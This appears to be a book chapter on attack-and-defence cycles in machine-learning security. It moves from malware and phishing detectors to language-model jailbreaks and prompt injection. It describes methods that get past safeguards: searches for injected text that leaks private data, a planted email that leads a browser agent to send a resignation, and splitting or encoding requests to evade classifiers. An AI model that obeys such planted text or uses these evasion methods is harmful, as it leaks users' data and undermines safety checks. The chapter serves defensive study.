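Researchers have measured how changes in malware affect detectors by training them on old programs and testing them on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) did this with 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. It tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests, much as the earlier spam filter adds up weights for words. MaMaDroid classifies apps by which of their functions call which others.

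In ten-fold cross-validation on a mix of apps from 2014, 2015 and 2016, the malware detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid had F-measures of 0.91 and 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and cross-validation usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data. A detector in use must also classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

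These tests used data with about 10% malware, because estimates of its share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Other researchers had tested detectors on data that were mostly malware, which can completely hide how detectors get worse as apps change. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even when the test apps were newer than the training apps. But a detector that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such data.

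An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when designers retrain them. A designer who reaches stage 4 every month can therefore still have a classifier that performs poorly in some months.

Pendlebury and colleagues attribute the loss to concept drift, but their data can't show how much of that drift was adversarial, or whether malware writers had tested their apps against Drebin or MaMaDroid. The writers may have been trying to evade commercial antivirus products, or may have written new malware for reasons unrelated to detection. Legitimate apps also change, for example when developers start using new Android functions.

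The labels can also be wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. Malware that evaded every antivirus program would count as harmless, and a detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm. The apps were old enough for antivirus makers to have corrected many early mistakes, but the most successful evasions are still the most likely to be missing from the data or mislabelled.

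A designer can still use these results to decide how often to retrain, since the detector loses accuracy whatever the cause. But the designer needs to know how much of the loss comes from evasion to decide whether to make the detector harder to evade.

### Attacks and answers in malware research

*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) arranges published attacks and defences into sequences in which each responds to the one before. The sequences start from PDFrate (which detects malicious PDF files), Drebin, and a detector based on a deep neural network.

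| Detector | Attack | Defence | Next attack | Next defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | Practise on a surrogate detector | Combine several classifiers and allow the verdict "uncertain" | Hide malicious content in a harmless file | Analyse what the file's scripts would do |
| PDFrate | Breed variants with a genetic algorithm | Limit the attacker's queries | Improve variants by hill climbing | – |
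| PDFrate | Breed variants with a genetic algorithm | Use features that stay the same under attack | – | – |
| Drebin | Change a few important features | Limit the size of the weights | Breed variants with a genetic algorithm | Learn to recognise the alterations |
| Drebin | Change a few important features | Limit the size of the weights | Insert content that makes the app look harmless | Make sure that added features cannot lower the score |
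| Deep network | Follow the gradient | Adversarial training | Mix several attacks | Adversarial training on a mixture |

The last defence still failed against some attacks, including other mixtures, and Li and colleagues found no defence that stops every kind of attack. They conclude that a designer often needs to know which changes an attacker can make, which is hard to know outside an experiment. This supports the emphasis on capability in stage 1 of the proactive cycle, but it also means a wrong guess there can undo the rest of the work.

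Stronger defences also had a drawback. Li and colleagues report that the latest PDF detector in the first sequence and the latest Android detectors still raise many false alarms. The earlier word-weighing filter shows why this can happen when added features cannot lower a score. If the designer replaces every negative weight with 0, the spammer gains nothing by adding "meeting" to her message. But the legitimate message "cheap meeting" now scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the filter blocks it.

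The sequences resemble the reactive cycle, but all the moves come from research papers and none from criminals. It is also doubtful that each move prompted the next. In the first sequence, the combined classifier supposedly prompted attackers to hide malicious content in harmless files, but Li and colleagues say elsewhere in the survey that the classifier's inventors had already tested it against that attack. In the second, the limit on queries and the hill-climbing attack that defeated it appeared in the same paper.

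Many studies had not yet led to a further exchange of attacks and defences. Among these, Li and colleagues list four that proposed an attack and then defeated it, eight that attacked detectors with no special defence, and five that proposed defences against some attacks. A research attack can go unanswered because nobody chose to write the next paper, whereas a malware writer whose program stops working has a financial reason to change it.

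### What real attackers do

Most of the attacks in the survey require some knowledge of machine learning, but criminals often manage without it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners therefore give defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

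Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that runs a deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

This evidence would miss a successful gradient-based attack, because the detector would be confident that the phishing page was legitimate and the page would not appear among the uncertain ones. People who report incidents also rarely know how the attacker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conference slides, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

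A 2021 contest suggests why simple methods appeal to attackers. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually judge such attacks by the number of queries, which favors the winner, but a criminal who pays for working time might prefer the attack that was ready sooner.

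Real systems also contain more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning layer at the end, so an attack that beats the deep network in a laboratory may never reach it in practice. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which changes worked.

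Malware is technically harder for an attacker to modify than an image. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, whereas changing one byte of a program may crash it. She also can't change an instruction only slightly, because replacing the command to write a file with the command to read one makes the program do something else. Adding text to the end of the file is much easier, and an attacker could try it without computing a gradient.

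More recent papers accept much of this argument but draw different lessons from it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit in network intrusion detection, where outsiders usually cannot query or inspect the detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker might make random changes and keep the best, but assumes that this attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as one with gradients. That assumption covers a less efficient version of the researchers' attack but leaves out attackers who take a completely different approach.

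### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want designers to include costs in the adversary model, because an attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach her goal. Suppose a successful phishing campaign earns $700. An old trick costs $10 to prepare and works 30% of the time, so the expected profit is 0.3 × 700 − 10 = $200. A gradient attack costs $500 and works 90% of the time, for an expected profit of $130, so the attacker uses the old trick.

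If a designer simulates only the gradient attack and stops it completely, an attacker who uses other methods is unaffected. The usual worst-case test would still record a great improvement, because it measures how much damage an attack could do, not whether anyone would find the attack worth using. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Researchers who test defences against the strongest possible attack would count many of these defences as failures.

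Cheap attacks may, however, be common only because defences are still too weak to stop them. If the designer reduces the old trick's success rate to 2%, its expected profit falls to $4, and the attacker switches to the gradient attack. We could then infer little from the absence of gradient attacks in 2022 about what attackers will do once the simple methods fail. Image spam gives this argument some support, because spammers accepted the extra cost of pictures when filters blocked their text messages.

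Blocking the old trick still lowers the attacker's expected profit from $200 to $130, and it may drive her away from less valuable targets. If success earns only $500, neither attack is profitable, because the gradient attack loses $50 on average and an old trick that works 2% of the time only breaks even (0.02 × $500 − $10 = $0).

The ranking can also change when the designer does nothing. If someone sells a tool that lowers the cost of the gradient attack from $500 to $100, the attack's expected profit on the original target rises to $530, and the attacker will switch to it even though the old trick still works. Phishing kits have already made other attacks cheaper in this way.

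Designers can respond to both arguments by repeating the proactive cycle. They can start with the attack that is most worthwhile for an attacker against the current system, fix that weakness, and then work out which attack would be most worthwhile against the repaired system. They would add the resource-intensive attacks that researchers study to the simulation when those attacks become worthwhile, or earlier if one success would be disastrous.

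Designers need estimates of what attacks cost, but research provides few. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses. None of the papers measured the cost of the attacker's own work.

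## Attack and defence cycles around language models

The user of a language model is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. A user who jailbreaks a model reads the result herself, while the victim of a prompt injection may never see the text that an outsider has planted.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that prompt injection works because models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only read. An assistant that can read and send email may forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, which is more harmful than a spam filter delivering an unwanted message.

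### The four stages with free text and tools

A spammer testing a filter learns only whether her message arrived, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can read the refusal and rephrase her request in the same conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with one prompt and 73% over several turns. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose roughly ninefold, to nearly 25%.

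Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in longer conversations than with single prompts. An attacker allowed several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns alone can't lower her success rate. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, and the gaps between their results don't measure the effect of persistence alone.

At stage 2, the author of a prompt injection has to write a text that works without knowing what the user will ask or what secrets the model can see. Shi and colleagues express her problem as an optimisation. Let u be the user's request, s the private information and x the planted text. She looks for the x that

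maximises the average of A(M(u, s, x), s) over the likely values of u and s,

where M is the model, and A is 1 if the model's output contains a working command that sends her s, and 0 otherwise. She can practise on invented conversations. The spammer's version of this problem had a limit, d<sub>max</sub>, on how far she could change her message. This one has no such limit, because the planted text doesn't have to resemble anything.

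Stage 3 is harder for language models than it was for spam. Recipients of spam complain, but nobody in a conversation with a successful jailbreak wants to report it, so the developer has to search its records or pay people to find and disclose jailbreaks. The victim of a prompt injection has a reason to complain, but first she has to notice that her assistant did something she didn't request.

At stage 4, the developer can retrain the model, add a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs, change its standing instructions, or restrict its tools, but must first decide whether the attack deserves a response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a common scale for this decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of cyberattack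 it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Added ability counts most, so a jailbreak that only helps with attacks anyone can already buy gets a low rating.

In the 2014 method for security evaluation, the designer decides when an impact matters. This scale would give developers a common way to decide this for cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

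### Google DeepMind's attack-and-retrain loop

Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, automated the proactive cycle for prompt injections that steal private data. Their loop has seven steps:

1. Choose a scenario, such as stealing a passport number through the calendar tool.
2. Generate 2,000 artificial conversations for it, each containing a different secret, and reserve some for testing.
3. Run programs that search for a planted text that makes the model reveal the secret.
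4. Measure the best texts on conversations that the search never used.
5. Have a language model write thousands of variations on the successful texts.
6. Pair each attack with a safe answer, in which the model does what the user wanted and ignores the planted text, and train the model on these pairs.
7. Run the search again on the retrained model.

Three search methods generated texts to attack Gemini 2.0. In the actor-critic method, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random fragments to a text and keeps those that make data theft more likely. TAP rewrites texts in ordinary language and keeps the ones that bring the model's output closest to the command the attacker wants. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test conversations when the model had no defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

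Google DeepMind used the loop in developing Gemini 2.5. The table compares success rates on the two models, both without the safeguards they have in Google's products.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with attacks made for Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New search, email tool, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New search, email tool, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
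| New search, email tool, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New search, calendar tool, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| New search, calendar tool, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New search, calendar tool, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that without the new searches, they would have wrongly concluded from the fixed set of attacks that the problem was mostly solved. Retraining nearly stopped attacks built from random fragments, but it did much less against attacks written in ordinary language.

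The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. Two of the three attack methods still did much worse against the new model when they targeted the calendar, so some of the protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The third, TAP, did almost as well as before. Finding its best calendar attack took 2,160 queries against the retrained model, Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

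Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow planted instructions better. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests.

A much simpler defence did better against TAP. After the untrusted material, the developer adds a warning telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, TAP succeeded against the calendar tool 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning also forbids disclosures that users sometimes want, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent.

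The experiments also showed that an attack adapted to a defence can do worse than one made for the undefended model. Shi and colleagues tried their three methods on eight defences added to Gemini 2.0, and the attack made for the undefended model did better in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences gave poor guidance to the programs searching for attacks without removing the underlying weakness, as obfuscated gradients did in image classifiers. A designer should therefore test a defence with both kinds of attack and judge it by the most successful one.

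### OpenAI's loop for a browser agent

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version.

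This attacker has an advantage over real ones because it can see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't. In one of its attacks, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

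OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked, gave the new version to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

OpenAI can also imitate attacks it observes in use and train against them in the same loop. The reactive and proactive cycles then differ only in where the attack came from.

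Outsiders can't easily tell how long one cycle of attack and defence takes. Fortune (2025) reported in October that users had already demonstrated injections against Atlas, including a web page with buttons that could put a malicious link on the user's clipboard. OpenAI described its security update on 22 December, but it made that update in response to attacks it had found internally, so the two dates don't show how quickly it responded to the users' discoveries.

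### Rapid response to jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers stop looking for a defence that resists every jailbreak and instead learn to block each new kind after seeing a few examples. The paper noted that people had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release.

Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak strategies in their experiment and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The strongest of five defences used these imitations and ordinary requests to retrain a guard model that screens inputs before the main model answers. The researchers set the guard's threshold so it would refuse about as many requests as before.

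On average across three main models, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of each strategy, such as those using a different code to disguise the request, success fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard had trained on the original examples alone, and 1.3% of the time when it had also trained on the imitations.

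The spam filter that learned "che4p" and then missed "ch3ap" had been trained on only one variant of a general trick. Imitations of an attack give a guard many variants at once, without anyone having to design a new feature. Another of the five defences used text patterns that matched the attacks, much like signatures. It also did well against attacks similar to the observed ones, but lost more of its advantage against the altered versions.

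The altered versions were prepared before the defence was, so these tests did not include an attacker who had studied the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knew how the response worked might design attacks to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards by reviewing the model's answers. They warn against relying on this approach where a single failure could do great harm, as Barth and colleagues did for reactive security in general.

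Rapid response shortens the repair but not the time it takes to notice the attack. Suppose the designer in the earlier example takes 40 of the 48 hours to notice the attack and 8 to repair the filter. If automation cuts the repair to 1 hour, L falls to 41 hours. With a search time of 2 hours, the adversary then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 96%.

Peng and two co-authors continued this research at Anthropic, where later work found that attackers got past classifiers that read only the input by scattering a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces of text. The kind of guard Peng and colleagues retrained also reads only inputs, so it may miss the same attacks, however many imitations it learns from.

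### Classifiers under public test

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples for each kind. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer before it is complete. To respond to a new threat, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

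The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues argue that these jailbreaks matter most because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at many steps, so one forbidden answer is of little use.

"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a test that offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a method of getting a guarded prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

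Many of the best attempts exploited the scoring. Participants disguised their questions as innocent ones, or obtained very long answers that collected points through their length. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding software, which let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Designers therefore have to test the whole system, including the software around the classifier.

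An improved version of the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. No outsiders had attacked this version when Sharma and colleagues reported these results, so the strong results against human attackers came from the earlier, less practical version.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model that was supposed to refuse eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

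Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have had a harder time. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them. However, a real attacker could continue for more than seven days.

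### The next generation of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found through continued attacks on the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier given only the answer.

These disguises have a drawback for the attacker, as "che4p pills meeting" did for the spammer, because they make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% in plain language to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The large difference between the two attacks worries them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

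Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a lighter screen in front of it. In the final system, the screen is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision on that traffic combines the results of both.

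A high-risk flaw in the table below is an attack that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. Running costs are relative to the earlier design.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Running cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
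| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, and this large saving is easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the final system had kept the earlier design's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests are also harder to compare because the systems protected different models and the rewards and questions changed.

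Anthropic also reports in its summary that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, to 0.05%. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a version of the earlier design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, and refusals fell by about a third from that baseline.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants in the paid programme had also failed to find one for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme then succeeded, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

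### Training attacker and defender together

In the loops at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the attacker works on one version of the model, and then the developer trains the next. Self-play removes this delay. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, trains a single model in both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker to get it past the safeguards, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate model judges the answer, which determines the reward or penalty for each role.

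Self-play has the same min–max form as adversarial training, but the attacker improves during training instead of choosing from a fixed set of small changes. An attacker that trains against an unchanging defender gains little by searching further once it finds a trick that works. When the defender learns to block that trick, the attacker has to find another. In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

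Training against more varied attacks should prepare a defender for more kinds of attack, but the variety of those attacks doesn't measure how well the defender resists outside attackers. The same model writes the attacks and learns to resist them, so its training won't include any attack it doesn't generate. The judge is another weak point, because if it mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the defender is rewarded for giving that answer.

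The Gemini results are also a reason for caution, because they show that a model can remain vulnerable to an attack method used in its training. Google DeepMind trained the model on attacks that included some from TAP, but a new TAP search still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. Self-play runs for many more rounds than that training did and may do better, but only new attacks on the finished model can show whether it does.

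### Faster cycles and their cost

Automation speeds up both the adversary and the designer. The earlier formula, L/(L + A), depends only on the ratio of the response time L to the search time A, so if automation cuts both times to a tenth, attacks that succeeded 96% of the time still do. The designer gains only by speeding up more than the adversary does or by making the adversary's search harder.

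Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks have become harder for human experts to find. AISI found that the time needed to discover one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the figures as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Davies works at AISI, so these accounts amount to one finding. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

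With these times in the formula, the adversary's share still depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. With L at 48 hours, raising A from 10 minutes to 7 hours lowers the share from 99.7% to 87%. If the developer also responds within 6 hours, the share falls to 46%. The calculation assumes one attacker at a time and a complete repair. An automated search may also need much less time than an expert.

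Protection also varies with the type of harmful content. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies found only a weak relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation), and attributes the gains in resistance to deliberate engineering. Developers therefore can't expect models to become harder to jailbreak just because they become more capable.

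The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. It combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to its own press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

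That figure applies only to a search through known techniques. Someone who designs a new attack for one of these models might spend more or less, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. If several models can help with the same task, a criminal will choose the one that is cheapest to break, so an expensive defence at one company may only send her to another. This doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the attacker has to target whichever assistant her victim uses.

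Defenders need more money than attackers. Anthropic paid outsiders about $95,000 in its first test and $55,000 in the public one, on top of its staff and computing costs. Large developers can spread such sums over millions of users. A small company that builds an assistant on someone else's closed model usually can't retrain the model or inspect its internal computations, so it has to rely on added classifiers, warnings and limits on the assistant's tools.

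### Models that nobody can recall

The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download and run it. This changes every stage of the reactive cycle for jailbreaks. The adversary has full knowledge of the model and can attack her own copy as often as she likes, without the developer seeing the attacks or a provider blocking her account. If somebody reports an attack, the developer can publish a better version, but the adversary will keep the old one.

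In the formula, L has no limit when the adversary has a copy of the model on her own computer. She can also run it without a separate input or output classifier. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, cited by Help Net Security, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Keeping a model closed is not enough to protect it, however. Attacks on one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model, succeeded 88% of the time.

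The developer of an open-weight model can defend against jailbreaks only through the proactive cycle, and must finish it before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model further on their own data.

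Open models also help defenders. Peng and colleagues used one to write their imitation attacks and another as the guard, and a small company could do the same. Defenders can also react more easily to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, because the person who runs the model is the likely victim and has good reason to keep the classifier on and install new versions.
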